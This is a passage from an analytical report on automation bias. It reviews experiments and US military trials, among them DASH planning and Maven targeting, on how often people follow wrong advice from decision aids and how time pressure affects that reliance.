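An operator who checks every recommendation takes 2 + 10 = 12 seconds and saves no time. An operator who checks half of them takes 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 seconds on average and saves 5 seconds.

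Suppose further that the aid is 90% reliable, that a check catches 80% of its errors, and that a check never leads the operator to overturn correct advice. Then

accuracy = 90% + 10% × share of cases checked × 80%.

| Share of cases checked | Average decision time | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 seconds | 98% | 80% |
| Half | 7 seconds | 94% | 40% |
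| None | 2 seconds | 90% | 0% |

In this example, every second saved costs 0.8 percentage points of overall accuracy, and 8 points on the cases where the aid is wrong.

A shorter decision time does not prove automation bias. An operator who is right about 80% of the time alone, as in the earlier examples, becomes both faster and more accurate by accepting every recommendation. Checking every recommendation would take as long as working alone but raise accuracy from about 80% to 98%. An organisation can therefore use the same aid mostly to save time or mostly to improve accuracy, and it chooses between them when it sets how many cases an operator must handle in an hour.

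Accepting recommendations without checking them can increase the total number of errors if the organisation uses the saved time to handle more cases. Working alone at 12 seconds each, the operator handles 300 aircraft an hour and misidentifies 60. With the aid and no checking, the operator handles 1,800 an hour and misidentifies 180, which is half the error rate but three times as many errors per hour. If the operator checked every recommendation, they would again handle 300 an hour and misidentify only 6.

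Accuracy also depends on which cases the operator checks. In the table, an operator who checks half the cases picks them without regard to how doubtful they are. Suppose instead that the operator can recognise the more doubtful half, and that 80% of the aid's errors fall there. Checking only that half still takes 7 seconds on average, but it catches 64% of the errors (80% of 80%), so accuracy is 96.4% instead of 94%. Participants who check the doubtful cases should take longer on average when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right, so if they take equally long on both, they are probably not picking out the cases that need attention.

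Checking can also introduce errors, which the model does not include. If it leads the operator to overturn 5% of correct recommendations, checking everything gives an accuracy of 93.5% instead of 98%. With an aid that is 95% reliable, the same operator would reach about 94.3% by checking everything, slightly worse than by accepting every recommendation. When the aid's reliability is above about 94%, this operator loses both time and accuracy by checking, unless they can tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

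Checking a recommendation can take less time than doing the job alone. It takes as long in the aircraft example because the operator has to read the same instruments either way, but a plan is often quicker to check than to devise. If planners need 19 minutes to write a plan, and can read a computer's plan in one minute and check it in five, they save 13 minutes while still checking everything. The actual saving depends on how long people need to check the computer's plans, so an evaluator has to time people while they use the aid.

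### The US Air Force planning trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, software developers work alongside military staff for about two weeks, build tools for one part of battle planning and test them in a simulated conflict. The official accounts of the first three trials are news articles by Deb Henley of the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing.

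The third trial, in September 2025, produced the best-known figures. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain devised "courses of action", or outline plans, for problems such as striking a distant target or moving aircraft to another base. According to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines' recommendations were "up to 90% faster", and 97% of those from the best tool were valid. Some later accounts, including one by the Lithuanian news site diena.lt, swapped the 90% and 97% figures, reporting that AI worked 97% faster and that 90% of its options were acceptable.

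Even in the right order, the numbers compare people working alone with software working alone. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, said the software produced its plans in under a minute. This doesn't quite match the other figure, since a 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes. Either way, the timing apparently ended when the software delivered its plan, before anyone had read it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the output "80% solutions" and a starting point to build from. An assisted planner's decision time should include the time she and her colleagues spent on the remaining 20%, but Henley gives no figure for it.

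In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ohlund explains that the comparison also favoured the software in several ways. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot parts of them, while the computer did not. The developers of the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for their software. The machine's time of under a minute does not seem to include this human work. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force lists between a problem and an executable plan.

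Faster machines can give people more to check. In the second trial, in August 2025, the software chose weapons for identified targets. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). By the reporter's calculation, the AI was about 400 times faster per plan. But some of its plans were not viable, and Claude called the mistakes subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. He concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

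A planner who checked all ten plans within the 16 minutes that staff took to write three would have about 95 seconds for each. That may be enough to notice a missing aircraft, but it seems short for discovering that a sensor will not work through cloud. The planner could save time by checking only the first few, but would then be relying on the software to have put the best ones first.

The problem is worse at the volumes the Air Force advertised. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to review one company's output. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the tools ranked their solutions. Ranking makes the volume manageable,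 but it also determines which options a person considers. The same article quotes Ohlund as saying that the machines made recommendations "16-fold faster", a far smaller gain than the 400-fold one for what appears to be the same trial. Both figures compare machine time with human time, so a commander can learn little from them about how soon a crew using the tool would be ready to act.

The first trial, in April 2025, timed people using an aid. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. The software recommended which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports Colonel Christopher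 Cannon as saying that the human-machine team's average decision time had fallen seven-fold.

This figure is the most relevant of the Air Force's, but it is hard to interpret. Cannon called it an initial analysis, and Henley's article gives neither the times behind the ratio nor the number of battle managers. The times matter because a fall from 14 minutes to two would leave time for a serious check, while a fall from 70 seconds to ten might not. The unaided scenario also came first, as in the laboratory task with the fixed order of trials, so some of the gain may reflect practice. Battle managers had helped the developers refine the tools during the sprint, so they would have been unusually well-prepared users.

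The published account also does not establish how the software affected the correctness of decisions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes more decisions without a loss of quality. Cannon said only that errors in the machines' answers were "on par with human error", which does not show how often the battle managers caught those errors or what share of their final decisions were right. The Air Force's accounts give no separate accuracy rate for cases where the software was wrong, and mention no planted errors.

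Later trials have not yet filled the gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment called MASH in which the Air Force again reported faster decisions, but its analysis was still under way. Researchers collected data on workload in the latest DASH trial. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that a well-designed human-machine team can free some of an operator's mental resources. Parasuraman and colleagues found a similar benefit with the drone operators, and it may be more important than faster decisions.

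### Twenty people against two thousand

In a widely repeated claim, Probasco (2024) reports in the CSET study *Building the Tech Coalition* that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom. The Corps used roughly 20 staff, while the earlier cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000.

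Probasco compares only the number of people, 20 against 2,000, which is a factor of 100. But Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that the system reduced the time needed for accurate targeting by that factor. If the small cell matched the large one's performance, it presumably handled targets at about the same pace, with far fewer staff.

A reduction in staff on that scale would still be remarkable, although the comparison is rough. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The Corps practised in exercises, sometimes with live fire at practice targets, while the earlier cell worked in a real war. Satellites and communications had also improved in the 20 years between them, so the software cannot account for the whole difference.

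Much of the gain in speed probably comes from the tasks surrounding the decision. According to Probasco, staff without Maven collect and process data, match munitions to targets and request permission by hand. Maven gives them direct access to satellite images, highlights the ones an analyst should review, and passes the request electronically through the chain of command to the firing unit. The electronic routing shortens the process without requiring anyone to think faster, though the highlighting may well change an analyst's judgement.

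Wartime strike counts also don't show how long each decision took. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but each decision may have taken longer, because many teams can work in parallel and staff may have examined some targets long before the first attack.

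Probasco writes that Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If one officer had to approve or reject every target, they would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people shared the work equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per target. Either would be more than enough time to read a recommendation. But the checks include confirming that the computer has identified the target correctly and that attacking it would be lawful, and 72 seconds may not be enough for those checks unless other people have already done most of them.

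## What a wrong recommendation does to correctness

People usually make more mistakes when an aid recommends the wrong answer than when they have no aid. Researchers have seen this in simulated flying, air defence and medicine, among students and professionals. The increase in mistakes varies widely and depends heavily on whether participants had better evidence in front of them.

### Ignoring instruments that were always right

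In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer monitoring aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever a gauge entered its red zone and another whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Participants missed a gauge event if they didn't respond within ten seconds, when the gauge returned to normal.

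Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, it gave 88 correct instructions and six wrong ones, and failed to announce the other six events. The researchers warned participants that the monitor could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. They could therefore check any instruction about a gauge by looking at the gauge.

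| What the monitor did | Events | Correct with the monitor | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 94% | 82% |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 59% | 97% |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 35% | practically 100% |
| All events | 100 | 88.7% | 83.7% |

On the six events without an alert, students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 and students without it missed 0.18. (Skitka gives the accuracy of students with the monitor on these events as 65% in her discussion, but her average implies 59%.) Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. Students without the monitor had no instructions to follow, so Skitka reports no score for them on those events. The figure of practically 100% comes from subtracting their other scores from their total.

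These mistakes are good evidence of automation bias, because participants had better information on the same screen and knew it was better. They did not check the monitor even though they underestimated its accuracy. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both alerts and instructions was 94%.

Even so, the monitor helped overall. It raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points on the 88 events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 it got wrong, a net gain of five correct responses in 100. If people responded the same way to a worse monitor, it would have to be right about 80% of the time to break even. Accounts of the experiment often leave out the gain. The abstract by Skitka and colleagues reports that participants without automation outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following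 the Computer* (2000) said the results should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpits. Both are right about the events on which the monitor failed, but the students with the monitor did better over all 100 events.

The aided students averaged 88.7 correct responses out of 100, barely more than the 88 a student would have scored by doing exactly what the monitor said and nothing else. They caught some of the monitor's errors but made about as many mistakes of their own on events where its instructions were correct.

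### Recommendations and the facts behind them

In their 1990 aircraft-identification experiment, Crocoll and Coury gave some participants a recommendation about what to do and others only information about an aircraft's status. Both improved performance when they were reliable, but when they were unreliable, the recommendations harmed performance more than the status information did. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman later found the same difference in their sensor-to-shooter experiment, though only at the higher of its two levels of reliability.

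A wrong fact may be easier to catch than a wrong conclusion because it can conflict with other facts. Suppose an aid wrongly reports that an aircraft is descending. An operator who also sees that the aircraft is inside an airliner corridor and flying at an airliner's speed has some reason to doubt the report. If the aid instead uses the same faulty altitude data to label the aircraft "enemy", the operator sees only the label and may never notice the conflict.

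The engineer Mary Cummings studied a more complicated decision, the retargeting of Tomahawk cruise missiles already in flight. When an urgent new target appears, the operator must choose which missile to divert. A nearby missile may have too little fuel or the wrong warhead, or its original target may be too important to give up. Cummings found evidence of automation bias when the software recommended a single course of action. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argues that once a computer has produced a solution, people tend to disregard contradictory information or not search for it, and that urgency can make this worse.

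A wrong recommendation is harder to catch in this task than in the flight simulator, where one glance at a gauge could show that an instruction was wrong. To tell whether the software has picked the wrong missile, an operator has to compare that missile with the alternatives, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save.

### A robot's random opinion

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants could check a recommendation only against their own memory. They took part in a simulated drone mission over 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph carried either a tick, for enemy fighters, or a tilde, for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say, with no time limit, which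 symbol it had carried.

After participants had answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. It agreed with them on half the trials and disagreed on the rest, regardless of whether they were right. Participants then answered again, rated their confidence again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned which answers were right. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. The researchers had also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire at anyone was not a safe choice.

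Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with students in a laboratory and then with American adults online.

| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed the answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
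| Went against the first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot's random advice contradicted their answer, people changed it more often than not, and they kept the new answer when deciding whether to kill. On those trials, accuracy fell by 18 points among the students and 24 points among the online participants.

Those losses apply only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Hardly anyone changed an answer when it agreed, so accuracy over all the trials fell by roughly 9 points among the students and 12 points online. UC Merced's press release, *Study*, obscures this by reporting that accuracy fell from about 70% for first choices to about 50% for final ones, but over all trials the students' final answers were right about 63% of the time.

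The students' averages imply that they changed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong. The online figures are harder to reconcile. In the researchers' statistical model, online participants also changed incorrect answers more readily than correct ones, which should have left more of their final answers right than changing both equally often. Equal rates would have left about 45% right, but the reported figure is 41.3%. The 24-point loss is therefore best treated as approximate.

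Making the robot more humanlike made little difference to how persuasive it was, contrary to what the researchers expected. Students changed their identifications about as readily for a projected image as for a life-sized machine standing two metres away. Online, participants changed their answer 67.9% of the time when an animated humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking device with cameras did, and 65.1% when the device showed its opinion only in a text box. Military aids look much more like the text box than the humanoid, so the small difference makes the result more relevant to them.

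In both experiments, people were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to simulate killing. Bad advice to attack may therefore be somewhat less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire, at least among people who have no military training and have just seen pictures of children.

### Was it unreasonable to change the answer?

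Holbrook and colleagues describe their participants as "dramatically disposed to overtrust and defer to unreliable AI". The advice was random and so deserved no weight, but participants did not know that. The robot told them that it could process images like those in the task and would give an independent assessment, but also that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. It did not tell them how often it was right, and it agreed with them on the practice trial.

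Given that introduction, people had good reason to expect the robot to do well. Remembering which of eight pictures carried a tick is hard for a person but sounds easy for a machine with a camera. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Suppose a student who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the student should expect the robot to be right about 61% of the time, and would do best to accept its answer unless they remember that picture well.

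That is roughly what people did. Students who kept their answer after a disagreement had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed. The online averages were 67 and 50. These ratings are not probabilities, but they show that people mostly changed their answers when they were unsure.

Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. This is a fair point, but 12 trials are weak evidence. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a student who was right 72% of the time on about four of 12 trials on average, and by chance on six or more in about one session in six. To infer that the robot was faulty, the student would also need to know their own accuracy. Without feedback, a student who sees six disagreements can just as easily conclude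 that their own memory is poor.

The experiment therefore shows how far bad advice can move people who cannot check it, which is worrying if an armed force fields an aid without knowing how accurate it is. It is weaker evidence that participants gave the advice more weight than what they knew justified. The flight simulator experiment is better evidence of that, because the students ignored gauges they knew were accurate.

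### Why people follow wrong advice

Suppose an aid labels an aircraft "enemy", the altitude and heading on the same screen point to an airliner, and the operator fires. The operator may never have looked at the readings, or may have looked without taking them in. They may have read them correctly but discounted them, assuming the computer knew better. They may have anchored on the label, starting from "enemy" and adjusting too little as they read the rest. Or they may have made less effort because they felt that the computer shared responsibility for the decision.

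All of these end in the same commission error, so an experimenter needs more than the final answer to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What an experimenter should find |
|---|---|
| Not looking | Eye movements or mouse clicks show no check of the readings, and the error becomes rarer when the readings are as prominent as the label |
| Looking without taking in | The operator's eyes reach the readings, but the operator cannot report them afterwards |
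| Discounting | The operator can report the readings, and still prefers the label when both are equally prominent |
| Anchoring | The label has more influence when it appears before the readings than after them, even if the operator examines the same readings for the same time |
| Sharing responsibility | Errors become rarer when the operator alone must answer for the result |

Skitka tested whether people fail to look at conflicting evidence or see it and discount it, by making sure that they knew both pieces of evidence. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with two engines. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges (90%, 80% or 50%) and with an airport either near or far away. If people discount evidence because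 it does not come from a computer, they should favour the computer even when the gauges are equally reliable.

Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and on average they showed no significant preference for the computer over the gauges. A scenario about a car's engine, with 69 other students, gave the same average result. Skitka concludes that people in the flight simulator probably followed wrong instructions because they failed to check them, and that commission and omission errors are both basically failures of vigilance.

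This is good evidence against a general habit of discounting, but the average hides differences between people. In the engine scenario the students formed two clusters, one choosing the computer about 12 times in 18 and the other about six times, so some people may discount gauges while others discount computers. The students also only said what they would do, and in the cockpit study with the false engine alert, pilots' own accounts were a poor guide to their behaviour. People who see two written reliabilities side by side, with no time limit, may reason well about evidence that they would neglect in flight.

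In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, and that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks shifts attention away from whatever the automation is handling. This usually works because the automation is usually right, and each success gives the operator less reason to check the next time. The same inattention then leads to an omission error when the automation fails to flag an event, and to a commission error when it gives a wrong recommendation. On their account, the lapse can occur even while the operator is looking at the right instrument, so a record of eye movements may show a check that did not help the operator.

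The account explains why a person can know that the gauges are always right and still follow a monitor that contradicts them. It also predicts more errors when other tasks compete for attention, as the joystick task did in the flight simulator. But students with the monitor were not significantly better at the joystick task than students without it, and they found the work just as difficult. If they paid less attention to the gauges, they apparently did not use much of the freed attention for other tasks. Perhaps they just relaxed, which would still expose them to the monitor's errors without improving their performance elsewhere.

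Holbrook and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether people fail to check other information or check it and then discount it, because participants had no instrument to check. Anchoring on the robot's answer is also unlikely to explain much, because participants answered before they heard the robot. If anything, they should have anchored on their own first answer. They often abandoned that answer, which suggests that they gave the robot's opinion a lot of weight as evidence. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to change their answer, which fits this explanation better than politeness or obedience.

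Skitka's questionnaires offer some support for shared responsibility as an explanation. Students who felt that the monitor let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). But they answered after the flights, so some may have adopted this view to explain their own behaviour. Students who believed that the monitor gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, but they may have come to believe this because they checked the monitor and discovered more of its mistakes.

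In a further experiment by Skitka, 48 of 144 students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with a co-pilot who helped monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Across all the crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. A second observer should help, but sharing the work may reduce each person's effort, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Having a second officer confirm a computer's recommendation may therefore add little if both officers watch the same screen and expect the computer to be right.

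Commission errors might also come from a preference for acting over doing nothing. In Skitka's flight tasks, the wrong instructions were to act, while the gauges generally indicated that participants should do nothing or something different. In her engine scenario, both sources indicated a shutdown, and participants no longer preferred the computer. So it is unclear whether the computer's authority or an urge to act produced some of the errors in the simulator. Holbrook and colleagues' participants leaned towards not firing, so an urge to act, if it exists, probably depends on the action.

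### Experts make these errors too

Most of these participants were students, but Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from their review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Skitka reports that a companion study at NASA also found it in two-person crews of qualified pilots, though the study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

In the mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. When its suggestion was right, the least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When its suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%. Experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by more than 36 percentage points.

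The radiologists could see the image throughout, so their own expertise was the main safeguard against the wrong suggestions. Expertise can protect people only if they use it on each case. Pilots or air defence operators who know what an airliner's flight path looks like gain nothing from that knowledge if they follow a label without looking at the track. Experience may even make people less attentive if they spent those years with an aid that was nearly always right.

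### Pooled estimates

The most cited attempt to combine results is *Automation bias* (2012), a systematic review of 74 studies by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. They calculate from a small group of comparable medical studies that wrong advice from a decision support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

This 26% increase is relative, so bad advice would raise clinicians' error rate from 40% to about 50%, but from 5% to only about 6%. The ratio does not apply well to other tasks. Students with Skitka's monitor missed more than 13 times as many unannounced events as students without it, largely because the unaided students missed almost none. Among Holbrook and colleagues' students, the share of wrong answers on disagreement trials rose from about 28% to 46%, an increase of roughly two-thirds.

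A larger and more recent analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. This average includes both trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong, so it cannot show how many of the AI's mistakes people caught.

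Few of the pooled tasks resemble targeting. Goddard and colleagues' 26% figure comes entirely from medicine. A clinician reading a scan or test result usually has minutes to decide, works on one case at a time and can often ask a colleague or order another test. An air defence operator may have seconds, several tracks to watch and an opponent trying to make the readings misleading.

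## What a tighter time limit adds

People who follow wrong advice in a hurry might also have followed it at leisure. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, everyone saw each photograph for 0.65 seconds, so the results show what people do after a glance but not how much the haste contributed. To isolate its contribution, researchers have to run the same task with the same aid under at least two time limits. Few have done so, and their results conflict. (Belgian experiments with drone operators, which used limits of 4 and 15 seconds, come later with the other studies of military personnel.)

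The usual hypothesis is that people with less time check less, and so follow more wrong advice. The rival hypothesis is that haste makes people worse at the task by about the same amount whether or not they have an aid. If so, hurried operators make more mistakes, but wrong advice misleads them no more than it misleads operators with more time.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The person in the earlier invented example correctly identifies 80% of aircraft unaided, 95% when a recommendation is right and 50% when it is wrong. Suppose a short time limit cuts the unaided figure to 70%.

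| | Ample time | Short limit, if haste does equal harm | Short limit, if people check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Recommendation right | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recommendation wrong | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Overall, with a 90% reliable aid | 90.5% | 80.5% | 88% |

Under the rival hypothesis, haste lowers performance by ten points in every row. If haste instead makes people check less, performance falls by 25 points when the aid is wrong but only 2.5 points overall, because people who accept recommendations unchecked still benefit from the correct ones. A good aid can therefore seem to protect people from time pressure when they have stopped checking it. Researchers can tell the difference only by analyzing the trials with wrong advice separately.

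Following an aid more often in a hurry can also be sensible, because haste, like a blurred picture, weakens a person's own evidence. If an aid is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, it is right in about 69% of its disagreements with someone who is right 80% of the time. If haste lowers that person's accuracy to 70%, the figure rises to about 79%. An increase in following shows greater automation bias only if it is larger than the weaker evidence justifies.

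### Half the time to search a suitcase

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. Some participants worked alone, while others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the advice appeared before the inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance with and without an aid, as the rival hypothesis predicts. In another experiment, the advice appeared after the inspection but before the final decision, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working alone.

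Perhaps people who get advice after a rushed search can use it to correct some of their mistakes, whereas people who see the advice first still have to search in a rush afterwards. These corrections might reflect sensible use of the aid or uncritical acceptance, and performance over all trials cannot show which. But participants clearly did not accept everything the aid recommended, because those with an aid mostly did worse than it would have done alone. The shorter limit also never improved overall performance, as it could have done if haste had made people defer to a highly reliable aid.

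Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each bag people checked. Forty-five people with no screening experience looked for guns and knives in 240 X-ray images, half of them with an aid that was right 85% of the time. They saw each whole image for a fifth of a second, then only the part inside a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record what they examined. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10.

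Average accuracy was 90.4% with the longer limit and 83.7% with the shorter one, and the aid did not significantly change the size of that gap. When a bag held no weapon, hurried participants searched less of it before giving up, which fits the usual hypothesis's assumption that people check less when they have less time. Participants also searched less of such bags when they had the aid, but haste did not reduce the search significantly more with the aid than without it.

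But this aid gave people little reason to depend on it. It was right 85% of the time, while participants were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. In earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues, extreme time pressure made people follow automation more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the pressure in those experiments was much stronger and may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage analysis also combined right and wrong recommendations, so it could miss an increase in following that helped on some trials and hurt on others.

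The shorter limit added 9.4 percentage points to the share of weapons that people missed, but only 4.0 to the share of harmless bags that they called dangerous. The task's rules may explain part of this difference, because they counted running out of time as a "no threat" answer. In an air defence system that fires unless somebody vetoes the attack, the same hesitation would end in an attack.

### More deference or more disagreement?

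People may change their answers more often in a hurry simply because more of their first answers are wrong. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 American adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 26 pairs at each of three viewing times. After answering, participants saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

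| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures for first answers follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues published.)

Participants changed significantly more answers after a two-second look than after a ten-second one. But as Hua and colleagues point out, they also got more first answers wrong after the shorter look, so an accurate system's recommendations would differ from their answers more often. Because the system was so accurate, the number of wrong first answers roughly matches the number of disagreements. The number of changed answers was about 48% of the number of wrong first answers at two seconds and 46% at ten. By this rough measure, people were hardly more willing to defer to the system after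 the shorter look.

Participants could reasonably have deferred to the system more often at every viewing time. If their mistakes and the system's were unrelated, the system would have been right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements after a two-second look. Accepting every verdict would have produced 92.3% accuracy, well above what participants achieved. The extra changes of answer under time pressure therefore brought them closer to what the evidence justified.

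The results were less reassuring when the system made one of its planted errors. Its wrong verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of the starting level after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, which gives 258 trials per viewing time across all participants. The percentages also exaggerate the absolute differences, because starting accuracy was lower at the shorter times. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether time pressure makes people accept more errors.

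The study also does not test whether hurried people skip a check they could have made. The time limit applied only to looking at the faces. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but they could not look at the photographs again to check the system's verdict, even after a ten-second look. The shorter limit instead affected how well they remembered the faces.

Participants seemed more likely to follow wrong advice when they were less confident. When the system was wrong, they changed their answer to match it on 33% of the trials where they had called their first answer a guess, and on 6.7% of those where they had said "definitely". If a shorter look leaves an operator less sure, it may make bad advice more persuasive, even with unlimited time to consider it.

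### Puzzles under a running clock

The clearest evidence for the usual hypothesis comes from logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Participants could work out the best medicine from each alien's symptoms and its own set of rules. The aid recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It named the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

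One timer counted down the session, and another counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle, turning orange and then red. The timers put pressure on participants but didn't stop them from spending more than 60 seconds on a puzzle. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with the timers and some without. They scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for an inferior one and 0 for a wrong one. In the table, "faulty" advice includes recommendations of both inferior and wrong medicines.

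| | Time per puzzle, without and with timers | Average score, without and with timers | Agreed with faulty advice, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 86 and 44 seconds | 0.66 and 0.51 | not applicable |
| Advice first | 76 and 41 seconds | 0.77 and 0.74 | 41% and 59% |
| Answer first | 79 and 55 seconds | 0.79 and 0.76 | 36% and 44% |

Under time pressure, people without an aid scored much worse, while people with one scored almost as well as before. Those who saw the advice before answering also agreed with faulty advice significantly more often. The usual hypothesis predicts this combination. The increase in agreement was smaller among people who answered before seeing the advice, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as marginal.

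The extra agreement with faulty advice lowered scores fairly little. Faulty advice appeared on about 40% of puzzles, so an 18-point increase in agreement with it affects about 7% of all puzzles. If participants would otherwise have found the best medicine for all of these, inferior advice would have lowered their average score by about 0.04, and wrong advice by about 0.07. The average score actually fell by 0.03. Much of the extra agreement was probably with medicines that would have worked, or on puzzles that hurried participants would have got wrong anyway.

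Some of the measured over-reliance may not have been a response to the advice. A participant short of time might well choose the first medicine that works, and this will sometimes be the inferior one the aid recommends. The measure counts these coincidences as over-reliance, and the average score of the group without an aid does not show how often participants would choose the same medicine without advice.

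The timers also did not increase over-reliance in every group. Another group received, at random for each puzzle, no advice, advice before answering, or advice after giving an initial answer. This group agreed with faulty advice 50% of the time without the timers and 44% with them.

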